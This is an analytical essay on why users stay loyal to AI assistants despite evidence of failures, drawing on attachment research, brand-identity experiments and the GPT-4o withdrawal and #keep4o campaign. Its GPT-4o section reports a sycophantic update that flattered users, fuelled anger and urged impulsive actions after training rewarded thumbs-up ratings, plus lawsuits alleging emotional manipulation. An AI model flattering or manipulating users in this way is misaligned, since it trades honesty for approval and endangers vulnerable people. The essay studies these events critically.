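# User loyalty to AI assistants and resistance to evidence of their failures

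## What loyalty to an AI assistant is and how resistance to evidence is measured

AI assistants are chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Companion chatbots, such as Replika, work similarly, but their makers market them as friends or partners. Some people talk to these systems for hours every week, and some of them defend the chatbot when a study, a news investigation or a lawsuit presents evidence that it fails or does harm. Loyalty to an AI assistant means continuing to use, prefer and defend it when there is reason to reconsider. This loyalty affects safety because warnings and corrections help only the people who accept them.

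A user who rejects a critical report about an AI assistant may do so out of loyalty, habit or judgement. Suppose a newspaper reports that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and three regular users dismiss the story. The first is fond of the chatbot and dislikes hearing it attacked. The second has used it for so many months without trouble that they no longer consider that it could be wrong. The third has asked it the newspaper's questions and got sound answers. All three would say in a survey that the report had not changed their minds, so a researcher could not tell from that answer alone which of them was loyal.

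### Use, reliance, trust, attachment and loyalty

Use is any contact with the assistant, regardless of frequency or purpose. Reliance is acting on what the assistant says, whatever the user believes about it. Trust is the belief that it will perform well or act in the user's interest. Yan (2026) also distinguishes trust from reliance in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, a review of 51 papers on conversational AI, and uses "over-reliance" only for delegating a task without enough checking. Attachment is an emotional bond with a particular assistant or model. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* gives a useful test for attachment. A person who depends only on what an assistant can do should accept an equally capable substitute, while an attached person may not.

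Use, reliance, trust, attachment and loyalty can occur separately, as in a hypothetical office where the employer pays for a chatbot. The receptionist opens it every day because the manager counts logins, but ignores its answers. The accountant, short of time, pastes its summary into a report while suspecting that it contains mistakes, which is reliance without trust. The lawyer thinks highly of it but has never used it. The night guard talks to it about a divorce and would be upset to lose it, but would not trust it on a point of fact. The designer has no feeling for it and checks everything it produces, but when news breaks of the product's failures, argues for keeping it because switching would be a nuisance. This is loyalty of a sort, without attachment or much trust. The separation is incomplete because reliance and loyalty require some use.

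Hours of use are a poor measure of attachment, even if surveys find a link between usage and trust. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that older people who use AI a similar amount may do so for casual enjoyment, for occasional reassurance, or as a central part of managing their emotions.

### Heavy users of assistants and companions

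In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) studied how these states combine in users. They surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users who had spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot for at least a month, then interviewed 15 from each group. Replika users reported much more love for their chatbot than ChatGPT users did (a mean score of 6.61 against 2.44). They also reported more affective trust, the kind people place in someone they confide in (5.74 against 4.03). The two groups reported almost the same cognitive trust, which concerns competence (4.56 and 4.49).

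Users who felt a far warmer bond with their chatbot were therefore no more confident in its performance. Because the groups had chosen different products and also differed in age, education and income, the comparison cannot show how one person's confidence changes as their affection grows. But it is evidence against treating attachment and trust as a single quantity.

People also used the two products in overlapping ways. When respondents ranked 16 roles for their chatbot, ChatGPT users put "assistant" first and Replika users put "friend" first, as the marketing would suggest. But "advisor" came third for ChatGPT users and second for Replika users, who ranked "assistant" level with "partner". In the interviews, about half of the Replika users described practical uses such as writing help or language practice, and about a third of the ChatGPT users had turned to it for emotional support. One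 father first asked ChatGPT medical questions after his son was diagnosed with a chronic condition, and later confided in it. An engineering student who was lonely after moving to a new city used it as a counsellor. He said that deleting the app would feel like killing it, although he doubted that it was alive.

People who use an assistant for work can also have feelings about it, but the average ChatGPT user scored low for love and probably doesn't feel what Replika users feel. The sample is also limited for studying loyalty, because Manoli and colleagues recruited active, heavy users, partly through online groups for fans of each chatbot, and so missed anyone who had quit over a failure.

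### Measuring attachment

Researchers mostly measure attachment to chatbots with questionnaires, and the items differ a good deal in what they pick up.

Yang and Oshio (2025), psychologists at Waseda University, adapted a questionnaire on which people name the person they turn to for closeness, comfort and encouragement. They gave it to 56 young adults in China and let them choose AI as an answer. Each function had two items, and a participant who chose AI on either one counted as using AI for that function. By this fairly generous rule, 52% sought closeness to AI. The university's own account of the research reported that 75% of participants turned to AI for advice and 39% saw it as a dependable presence. The 75% figure is weak evidence of a bond, because giving advice is an assistant's ordinary purpose.

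The same researchers then built the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale, which measures two dimensions taken from research on human couples and friends. On this scale, attachment anxiety means needing emotional reassurance from the AI and fearing inadequate responses, and attachment avoidance means discomfort with closeness to it. These dimensions describe a style of relating, so a person can score low on both and still be fond of the assistant, or score high on anxiety without having one particular assistant they would miss.

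*Attachment to artificial intelligence* (Kasturiratna and Hartanto, 2025) comes closer to measuring the strength of a bond. Its 15-item AI Attachment Scale, developed over five studies with 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States, has three parts: emotional closeness, social substitution (turning to AI in place of people) and normative regard (treating AI as deserving respect or moral consideration). Scores stayed stable when people retook the test. The scale doesn't measure loyalty, because no part covers what people do when they learn something bad about the assistant, but scores may still predict it.

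The following items give a sense of the range.

| What the item is meant to capture | Sample item | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in competence | "I would take [ChatGPT]'s advice about school and work." | Manoli and colleagues |
| Trust based on the relationship | "I am willing to admit my worst mistakes to [ChatGPT]." | Manoli and colleagues |
| Seeking closeness | "Who is the person you most like to spend time with?" | Yang and Oshio |
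| Attachment to AI | "I often ask AI to show more feeling and affection." | *Beyond Overlap* |
| AI as part of one's identity | "Thinking about myself in relation to AI, I feel energized" | *Beyond Overlap* |

The last row shows that identity is hard to distinguish from affection. The identity scale in *Beyond Overlap*, a paper on how people include AI in their sense of self, covers emotional energy, relatedness and dependence. A person who simply likes the assistant's company could agree with many such items. Yan found the same problem across the field, where scales with similar names variously measure impaired control, emotional closeness or the handing over of tasks. No second coder checked Yan's classifications, but it is clear enough from the scales' descriptions that their contents differ.

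What people report about themselves can also differ from what they do. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study of students in which 92.9% showed companionship-style behaviour in their conversation logs, while 11.8% acknowledged using AI for companionship. A questionnaire alone would have missed most of this behaviour, although part of the gap may come from a broad definition of the behaviour.

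### The dispute over the word "attachment"

Psychologists first developed attachment theory to explain the tie between infants and caregivers. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) lists four functions of an attachment bond: the person wants to stay close to the figure, turns to it for comfort in distress, uses it as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from it. In the classic theory, liking someone and seeing them often is not enough. The article reports on a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their co-authors assessed 12 studies of social robots and chatbots against strict definitions of this kind. They concluded that people can form meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

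That is a finding of "not shown", which is weaker than "shown to be absent". The 12 studies were not exhaustive, and the team had lost its original search records and had to re-verify each study afterwards. The studies also covered physical robots and scripted chatbots as well as systems built on large language models, and findings about a robot pet may not apply to ChatGPT.

Other researchers share the doubt. Yang and Oshio themselves warned that assuming an attachment "can be hasty", since an AI cannot abandon anyone or offer touch. Their first test covered closeness, comfort and the secure base, but not distress at separation. Neuroscience News carried the caveat that their findings do not mean people are forming genuine emotional attachments to AI. In family studies, Guler, Coskun and Baser questioned the word in *Rethinking human-AI "attachment" in family systems*, a reply to colleagues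 who had argued that interactions with chatbots increasingly resemble the processes that attachment theory describes.

On the other side, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School argues that attachment theory is the right framework for companion chatbots because, unlike a celebrity or a treasured object, they respond actively, and they are always available, with little risk of rejection. The HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, which sets out this case, reports that Replika users rated their relationship with their companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. The evidence for calling the bond "attachment" is therefore stronger for companions than for assistants.

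Shu, Lai and He (2026), in *Human-AI attachment*, widen the definition of attachment by dropping the requirement that the bond be reciprocated. They use the term for a one-way emotional bond that a person forms through direct interaction with an AI. They also cite grief among Replika users when the chatbot became unavailable, which resembles the separation distress described in classic attachment theory. ChatGPT users' protests at the withdrawal of GPT-4o in 2025 may show the same distress over an assistant. But grief at a loss does not establish the other three functions of attachment.

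Much of this disagreement is about how strictly to define "attachment". The looser meaning is enough for studying whether a bond makes people resist evidence, provided that researchers measure the bond before they present the evidence. The strict meaning matters when someone borrows a prediction from attachment theory, for example that people who feel threatened will seek out the attachment figure. If the bond with a chatbot lacks the classic functions of attachment, there is less reason to expect that prediction to hold.

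Addiction raises a more practical problem because it can look like loyalty. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, describe people caught up in escapist role-play, relationships with artificial companions, or endless chains of questions. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) adds that the habit was affecting their daily lives. Impram and colleagues would want firmer proof before using the term. But if some users do lose control over their use, they may fully accept a critical report, think worse of the product, and still keep using it.

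### Three kinds of evidence and three outcomes

Evidence that might change a user's mind can be a critical report, a warning or a correction. A critical report is published evidence that an assistant fails or does harm. A warning is a general notice, given before or during use, that the assistant can be wrong or harmful, such as the small print under a chat box. A correction concerns one particular statement, such as when a user is told the right dose of a medicine after the chatbot gave the wrong one.

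Any of these can affect what the user believes about the fact in question, what the user thinks of the assistant, and what the user does later. These outcomes can differ, so a study that measures only one of them does not establish the other two. A student who learns that a chatbot misdated a battle may accept the right date and think no less of the chatbot, which is reasonable if it has been right many times before. An office worker may agree that the tool makes mistakes and still paste in its next answer unchecked because of a deadline. A parent may dismiss a report about harm to teenagers as exaggerated and still take the app off a child's phone.

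One of the Replika users whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed shows all three. Her chatbot once described sexualised violence in a way that gave her nightmares for days. She did not deny that this had happened or that it was harmful. But she excused the chatbot, saying that hurtful remarks came from "programming they don't control", and she kept backing up its conversations at least once a month. Her belief about the fact was accurate, while her opinion and behaviour stayed loyal. If she had been asked only whether the chatbot could produce harmful output, she would have seemed fully open to evidence.

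Measuring resistance also requires comparing users' ratings before and after they see the evidence. For example, attached users might rate an assistant at 9 out of 10 and other users at 6. After a critical report, the attached group might fall to 7 and the other group to 5. The attached users would still rate the assistant higher, but their rating would have fallen twice as far. A survey taken only after the report would miss this and make them look more resistant.

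A sounder design measures attachment first, then randomly assigns people within the more attached and less attached groups to read either the report or something unrelated. The report's effect in each group is the difference in average rating between those who read it and those who did not. Attachment is associated with resistance only if that difference is smaller among the more attached users. Even then, the cause is uncertain because researchers cannot randomly assign people to form a year-long bond with a chatbot. Attached users may also have more experience with it, which could give them good reason to change their ratings less.

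Four things could explain such resistance. The user may see the assistant as part of their identity, so that criticism of it feels like criticism of them. They may treat it as a friend and make excuses for it, as the Replika user did. They may trust it out of habit after a long run of good answers, and so follow it and overlook signs of error without feeling attached to it. Or they may be reasonably weighing a weak or outdated report against hundreds of exchanges that went well.

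## How users responded when GPT-4o was criticised and withdrawn

OpenAI offered the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT from May 2024 to February 2026. The company admitted that one version flattered users, families sued it over deaths and other harm, and thousands of people campaigned to keep the model. GPT-4o was a general-purpose assistant, but many of the campaigners had come to treat it as a companion. They were clearly loyal to it, but it is much less clear whether they rejected the evidence against it.

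### The flattering update and the first withdrawal

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what went wrong. The company trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main score that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers felt that the new version was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI released it. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger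 and urged impulsive actions, which OpenAI acknowledged could endanger mental health. The company began restoring an earlier version on 28 April. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable".

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it released GPT-5. During the launch demonstration, staff asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* described two kinds of complaint on Reddit. Some users had lost a tool they had built their work around, while others felt bereft. In one post with 10,000 upvotes, a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

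OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the sudden removal a mistake and promised "plenty of notice" before any later retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

### Lawsuits, rerouting and retirement

Families began suing OpenAI that August, and seven more lawsuits followed in November, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). The November suits alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Users Launch Movement to Save Most Sycophantic Version of ChatGPT* reported several wrongful-death suits over users who died by suicide after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged them. The courts had not decided these cases when OpenAI retired the model.

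In September 2025 many users discovered that ChatGPT could switch to a different model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, regardless of which model they had selected. They disliked this safety measure. OpenAI had described it in a blog post on 2 September, but many people learned of it only when GPT-4o's answers changed. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed it on 27 September. Users started a new petition asking OpenAI to stop passing off another model as GPT-4o.

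On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that newer models offered the warmth and creative help users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It mentioned neither sycophancy nor the lawsuits, so people who protested against the retirement were not rejecting a safety argument from OpenAI.

Some of their objections were sound. One petition pointed out that free users could not select GPT-4o, and that ChatGPT had been automatically switching others to GPT-5, so the 0.1% figure understated how many people wanted the model. Campaigners also had grounds to complain about the timing. According to a case file by the campaign group #Keep4o Community (2026), Altman had said in late October that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o". Three months later, the company gave two weeks' notice of the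 model's withdrawal.

The campaign has continued since. On 28 February about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, with several hundred paper cranes. In May the #Keep4o Community proposed that OpenAI sell access to an unchanged GPT-4o as a paid extra with a daily limit. In July an alliance led by an Austrian digital rights organisation asked for the model's weights (the numerical values that make it work), or at least a promise not to delete them. By 11 October a petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT had 23,930 signatures, while one asking OpenAI to release the weights for research had 472. 量子位 observed that the campaigners had gradually reduced their demands.

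Developers can still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which connects its models to other software. That access ends on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

### What protesters wrote in August 2025

In *Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied the first wave of protest. Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o, published on X by 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and checked it for ten signs of dependence, such as delegating work to the model or treating it as a companion.

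About 27% of the posts showed relational attachment, Lai's term for a companion-like bond. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." About 13% showed instrumental dependency, meaning the user relied on GPT-4o for work or other tasks. One person who had used it as a partner in a creative business called its removal a huge blow. About 6% showed both.

Most posts showed neither. The split is also approximate, because the counts behind these percentages add up to 501 posts, while Lai reports that 611 had at least one of the ten signs. The sample also depends heavily on a few people, since the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts.

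Lai suspected that individual complaints had turned into a collective protest because users had lost the choice of model. To test this, Lai used word lists to sort the posts by how strongly they described that loss. Lai used separate lists to identify rights-based protest, which appeals to users' rights, consent or say in decisions, and relational protest, which expresses grief or betrayal.

| How the post described the loss of choice | Posts | Rights-based protest | Relational protest |
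|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, or only by implication | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| As the removal of a choice | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| As coercion, with words such as "forced" | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Rights-based protest was more than three times as common in posts with coercion language as in the other posts. Relational protest was no more common, so the users who wrote about coercion were not just more upset in general.

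Lai thought this pattern resembled reactance, the resistance people feel when someone takes away their freedom to choose. According to reactance theory, which Jack Brehm set out in 1966, people then try to recover that freedom by refusing the change, finding a way round it or recruiting others. They tend to resist a limit more strongly when someone openly orders it than when it arises without an order. For example, an office worker who seldom uses GPT-4o would hardly notice if it slowly went out of fashion, but might still sign a petition on learning that OpenAI had removed it overnight. The worker need not be fond of the model and may even agree that it flatters people.

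Reactance is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it here is weak. The 51.6% represents 16 posts, which could have come from a handful of people. The two measures also overlap in meaning, even though Lai kept the word lists separate, because someone who writes that a company "forced" a change on them is already close to complaining about rights. If reactance was at work, a company that forces users off a harmful model may provoke resistance from people who would otherwise have accepted the evidence of harm.

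Lai's data show attachment to GPT-4o and protest over its withdrawal, but they leave open whether attached users rejected evidence of harm, because none of the ten signs covered users' views on such evidence. The posts were also written three months before the seven November lawsuits.

For *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) collected 150 posts from 8 and 9 August, nearly all of them on X, and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito concluded that strong attachment makes people less willing to accept compulsory updates, which leaves companies and regulators less time to change how a model behaves. That may well be true, but Naito measured how often people expressed attachment and did not compare how readily attached and unattached users accepted the change. Naito also put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category, which tends to raise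 the percentages.

### How campaigners answered the charge that GPT-4o was dangerous

Three days before GPT-4o's retirement, the #keep4o movement published its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), rejecting descriptions of the model as "excessively flattering" or "emotionally dangerous". The campaigners argued that critics had misunderstood what the model did for people, especially neurodivergent users, for whom it was a "cognitive bridge" to an often inaccessible world. "We are not replacing people; we are using 4o to better engage with them," they wrote.

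They supported this with their own survey of 604 users, in which 75% said their human connections had improved and 1% said their social lives had got worse. Among those who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid, 47% said their therapists viewed this positively, and none reported a negative view.

GPT-4o may have helped many of these people, despite the evidence that it flattered users. But the respondents had chosen to answer a survey run by a campaign to save the model, so people it had seriously harmed were less likely to take part. The users who tested OpenAI's sycophantic update in April had liked it, which is another reason for caution.

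The campaigners also objected to having their support from GPT-4o described as "addiction" or "delusion", which they called "not just insulting" but a dangerous mischaracterisation. They questioned OpenAI's motives too, asking why the company now treated the bond as a danger when it had once used it as a selling point. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, Altman had posted the single word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it does not settle whether the bond is harmful, because a company can encourage attachment and later be right to worry about it.

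The press release does not address the most serious evidence. It does not mention the lawsuits, and its timeline of OpenAI's conduct begins on 7 August 2025, after the April update. Replying that the faulty version lasted only a few days would not have answered all the criticism, because OpenAI also presented GPT-5 as less sycophantic than GPT-4o and less likely to foster unhealthy emotional reliance.

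The campaigners were less critical of research that supported them. They said Lai's study established that losing GPT-4o triggers "neurological" bereavement, although Lai analysed social media posts and took no neurological measurements. They also wrote that Lai had proved the uprising was mathematically predictable, but Lai reported an association and called the jump among the 31 posts suggestive. This looks like motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. However, people who write press releases have reason to overstate their case whatever they believe, and these writers may not have spoken for most users.

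### Objections to safety measures and to stigma

Lai, Naito and Wu did not record how users responded to the lawsuits or the safety evidence. Wu came closest by analysing 61,846 posts that 6,270 accounts published under #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to the one in dispute. In 46% of the 27,560 posts that made a demand or objection, users wanted OpenAI to account for its conduct, and in 42% they wanted it to restore or keep access to GPT-4o.

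About 13% objected to stigma. Wu's definition of this category includes posts that reject descriptions of users as addicted, delusional or victims of sycophancy. The category therefore probably includes some resistance to safety evidence, but it doesn't distinguish that resistance from other responses. A user who writes "I am not delusional" may be denying that GPT-4o does harm, or may accept that it has harmed others and be correctly saying that it has not harmed them.

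Of the posts with a demand or objection, 21% objected to changes in how the model behaved, including the rerouting of emotional conversations, safeguards against attachment and unnecessary warnings. Among these, 39% complained that the alternatives were inadequate and 30% valued GPT-4o's style or the quality of its answers. Only 12% appealed to trust or an emotional bond, compared with 38% of the posts that objected to stigma.

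According to these figures, people who opposed the safety measures argued mainly that their conversations were worse, and seldom that they were losing a friend. The finding is tentative because the category mixes safeguards with other changes, and Wu had not yet checked how reliably GPT-4o mini sorted the demands. People's public reasons may also differ from their motives.

The campaigners of the #Keep4o Community played down attachment in their case file. They cited an analysis of the same 61,846 posts and stressed that 44% of those with a clear theme concerned OpenAI's power and decisions, "not personal attachment". In the same analysis, however, a trusted relationship was the most common reason users gave for keeping the model.

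These users were loyal to GPT-4o but not to OpenAI. One Reddit user quoted in Tangermann's *ChatGPT Users Are Crashing Out Because OpenAI Is Retiring the Model* wrote, "No 4o — no subscription for me." OpenAI was itself one of the model's critics, so defending GPT-4o meant attacking the company, whereas customers who defend a favourite brand usually side with its maker against outside critics.

### How supporters of GPT-5 dismissed the complaints

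In *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, Lin (2025), a doctoral student at Heidelberg University, followed the first week of the argument on X, Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Lin called the work a mini digital ethnography, a short study based on reading and describing online conversations.

Lin found that supporters of GPT-5 tended to attribute the complaints to attachment. Some on Reddit described the critics as people who used ChatGPT only for conversation, not real work, or who were so lonely that they turned to AI for company. In an interview on 8 August, Altman suggested that the unhappy users wanted a "yes man". Yet Lin also saw users post side-by-side screenshots in which they thought GPT-4o had answered better, and they could be right about those answers even if they were attached to it. Others objected to losing their choice of model.

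Lin gave no counts and clearly sympathised with the protesters, so the ethnography cannot show how common such dismissals were. But it does show that campaigners discounted warnings because OpenAI had money at stake, and that GPT-5's supporters discounted complaints because the people making them were attached to GPT-4o.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) also leans towards the attachment explanation, saying that earlier work on companion apps supports reading the campaign as grief, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". It adds that no published study known to the researchers had yet measured whether the newer models really were colder, as users said. People had explained that complaint away for months before anyone tested it.

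Some criticism of GPT-4o came with insults, which makes users' reactions harder to interpret. In November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff called the model "insufficiently aligned" and added, "I hope it dies soon". Gizmodo opened its report on the retirement with a joke about "the saddest people you know" before describing the wrongful-death lawsuits. A GPT-4o user who dismissed that article might have been rejecting the allegations, the joke or both.

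## The view that users defend an assistant because it is part of their identity

According to the identity view, users can feel attacked when a report criticises only an AI assistant, because they treat the brand as part of who they are. Marketing researchers call this a self-brand connection. Someone with a strong connection takes bad news about the brand as bad news about themselves, and argues against it to protect their self-image. The idea goes back at least to the psychologist William James, who wrote in 1890 that a person's self includes "the sum of all that he can call his".

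Suppose a consultant has spent two years urging colleagues to use ChatGPT and now earns a living by training them. A newspaper then reports that the chatbot invents legal cases. The article doesn't mention the consultant, but if it is right, the consultant has given bad advice in public and is less of an expert than colleagues think. The identity view can explain why the consultant would take offence at the article and defend a company that doesn't pay them. However, the main experiments behind the view involved buyers of ordinary brands, not chatbot users.

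### Motivated reasoning and its limit

The identity view relies on motivated reasoning. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) explains how people can reason this way while believing that they are being fair. When people want only to be accurate, they think harder and use the methods they consider best. Those who want a particular answer search their memory for facts and rules that support it, then build a case that they think would persuade a neutral observer. They do not notice that they have recalled only part of what they know, or that they might have recalled other facts if they had wanted the opposite answer.

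Kunda argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it, and that otherwise they often accept the unwelcome one. The consultant could recall hundreds of sound answers from ChatGPT, or suspect that the newspaper had used an old version. Excuses would be harder to find if ChatGPT had just invented a case in the consultant's own work.

In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article saying that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the risk as serious. Among men, heavy and light consumers did not differ. The comparison with men helps separate the effect of motives from that of prior beliefs, which can produce the same pattern. In an earlier study, smokers found the US Surgeon General's report on smoking less persuasive than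 non-smokers did, but they may already have thought smoking less dangerous. Men presumably had much the same beliefs about caffeine as women, so beliefs alone would not explain why only the women at risk were less convinced.

In a later experiment by Sherman and Kunda, readers with a reason to dislike a caffeine study's conclusion listed fewer strengths in its methods than other readers did, and rated those methods as less sound. They still distinguished the stronger parts of the study from the weaker ones.

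These readers had their health at stake, whereas someone who identifies with a brand risks only their self-image. Separate evidence is needed to show whether a threat to self-image is enough to bias people's judgement.

### How people defend a favourite brand

The most direct way for users to defend an assistant is to argue against the criticism. In experiments published in 2000, Rohini Ahluwalia, Robert Burnkrant and H. Rao Unnava studied consumers who were committed to a brand, meaning that they wanted to maintain their relationship with it. The main result, according to *Enough Is Enough! When Identification No Longer Prevents Negative Corporate Associations* (Einwiller, Fedorikhin and colleagues, 2006), was that highly committed consumers may dismiss negative publicity by processing it in a biased way. These consumers think of counterarguments or dwell on what they like about the brand,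 according to *When does negative brand publicity hurt?* (Monga and John, 2008). A ChatGPT user who did the same might object that a test used strange questions, or that a newspaper that reported it has a grudge against AI companies.

When a finding is clearly true and hard to argue against, the user can accept it but call it uninformative, for example by pointing out that every chatbot makes things up. A fault that all brands share is no reason to switch. Ahluwalia and colleagues found that companies could use this defence too. A reply that made the bad news less useful for telling brands apart worked better on strongly committed customers than on weakly committed ones, who responded relatively better to a direct counterargument. Perhaps the committed customers had already thought of the counterarguments.

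Even if the fault is real and other products don't share it, the user can treat it as an isolated weakness. They can accept that ChatGPT is bad at legal citations, give citations little weight in their overall opinion, and still think it is clever and honest. Another user might conclude from the same false citations that its medical advice is suspect too.

Any of these defences may also be correct. Some tests are poor, and a chatbot that is bad at citations can be good at writing code. To find out whether a defence comes from identity, an experimenter needs to change the person's motive while keeping the evidence the same.

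### Experiments that weakened the motive

Self-affirmation experiments test whether people defend a brand to protect their self-image. Researchers have some participants think well of another part of themselves that they value. This should reduce their need to defend the brand if they are protecting their self-image, but it shouldn't change their rating if they rate the brand highly because they know its record.

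Shirley Cheng, Tiffany Barnett White and Lan Nguyen Chaplin used this method in a 2012 paper. They ran two experiments, one with 30 women and one with 170 undergraduates, according to Boing Boing (2011). They measured self-esteem before and after showing people negative information about a favourite brand, The Daily Illini reported in *University researcher explores how connection to brand affects self esteem* (2011). Self-esteem fell most among people with a strong self-brand connection and hardly changed among those with a weak one.

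People who felt strongly connected to the brand still kept a favourable opinion of it. But after an unrelated self-affirmation task, they lowered their ratings just as weakly connected people did, according to the summary that Gizmodo Australia quoted. Greater knowledge of the brand does not easily explain this, because the task gave them no information about it.

"So it's really more about the self than the brand," White said in the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Research*. White also thought the finding explained why so many Toyota customers had ignored bad news after the company's recalls. That explanation is more speculative, because a driver whose Toyota had run for ten years without trouble had a reason unrelated to self-image to discount the news.

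*When a Threat to the Brand Is a Threat to the Self* (Lisjak, Lee and Gardner, 2012) reports four studies in which only some of the people who identified with a brand defended it. Those who did had low implicit self-esteem, meaning that indirect tests suggested they felt less positive about themselves, and they defended the brand when the researchers had made them think about themselves. In Van Camp's *Love Thyself, Love Thy Brand*, some participants who liked Starbucks and had low self-esteem rated the company more favourably after reading an editorial criticising it. Reasonable doubts about the editorial would not normally explain a higher rating, though they could explain an unchanged one.

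For the affirmation, students at Northwestern University compared their university's students and professors with those of another university on qualities such as intelligence. After praising their own university, students with low self-esteem no longer defended Starbucks.

The agreement between these two teams is the best evidence for the identity view. That evidence is limited, though, because Lisjak and colleagues tested only American college students and two brands, Starbucks and Facebook.

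*When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* (Cohen, Aronson and Steele, 2000) found that self-affirmation can also make people fairer to evidence unrelated to brands. In *Motivated Resistance to Counterattitudinal Arguments* (Correll, 2000), it reduced bias only in participants who considered the issue important. Without affirmation, Correll's participants rejected strong arguments against their position as readily as weak ones, so they were less sensitive to quality than Sherman and Kunda's caffeine consumers. Affirmed participants gave the strong arguments more credit. If the same is true of AI users, affirmation should change the minds of people like the consultant but have little effect on someone who merely finds ChatGPT handy.

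Yu's thesis *Cultural Influences on Brand Identification and Brand Defense*, which Gardner supervised, used the basic procedure with a broader group. In the first study, 502 American and East Asian adults read invented blog posts attacking the iPhone and Nike, then rated the change in their opinion from −8 to 8. The Americans' opinions fell slightly on average (−0.59), while the East Asians' rose (1.21).

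The East Asians defended both brands more than the Americans did, and they may also have identified with them more, which would fit the identity view. Yu concluded that the Americans had identified more, which would count against the view. But as Yu describes the questionnaire, low scores meant strong agreement, and the Americans had the higher scores.

Participants also defended the iPhone more than Nike (0.50 against 0.12). Yu had expected this because people carry their phones all day and customize them. Heavy users do much the same with a chatbot, so they might identify with it more than with a brand of coffee. But the gap was small, and because the study included only one brand of each kind, it may reflect something particular to Apple or Nike.

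People can also keep a good opinion of a criticised brand without identifying with it. Monga and John asked 44 students to rate the prestige of Mercedes-Benz and, two weeks later, had them read that a new line of its cars had serious manufacturing problems. Among analytic thinkers, who look for causes in the thing itself, the rating fell from 6.14 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. It stayed at 6.30 among holistic thinkers, who also consider the thing's circumstances.

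The holistic thinkers were more likely to blame factors outside the company's control. In another of Monga and John's studies, holistic thinkers made fewer such excuses and lowered their opinion of the brand when a second task distracted them. An AI user with the same habit of thought might blame a chatbot's error on a badly worded question, and would look loyal in a survey.

### What happens when the news is severe

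Einwiller and colleagues tested whether people's identification with a company protects it no matter how bad the news is. They recruited 210 shoppers at a mall in San Diego and asked them to imagine inheriting $50,000 in mutual funds run by Conscience Funds, a fictitious company. The shoppers read a flyer about its policy of investing in socially responsible businesses and rated statements such as "Conscience Funds shares my values". The researchers divided them at the median into 106 strong and 104 weak identifiers.

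Each shopper next read one of three randomly assigned versions of an invented newspaper article. The article ranked the company's earnings 82nd, 117th or last among 163 funds. It said analysts advised investors to hold their shares, consider selling or sell at once. The shoppers then rated the company and said how likely they were to keep their money there, invest more and recommend it to a friend. The table gives average scores, with investment intention on a nine-point scale and attitude on an eleven-point scale.

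| Ranking in the article | Investment intention: strong identifiers | Investment intention: weak identifiers | Attitude: strong identifiers | Attitude: weak identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82nd of 163 | 6.42 | 4.16 | 8.48 | 5.78 |
| 117th of 163 | 4.27 | 3.33 | 6.65 | 4.99 |
| Last | 2.29 | 1.74 | 3.19 | 2.72 |

Among people who read that the company came 117th, those who identified strongly with it still thought better of it than those who identified weakly. Among people who read that it came last, the two groups did not differ significantly. Einwiller and colleagues concluded that identification reduces the effect of moderately bad news but not of extremely bad news.

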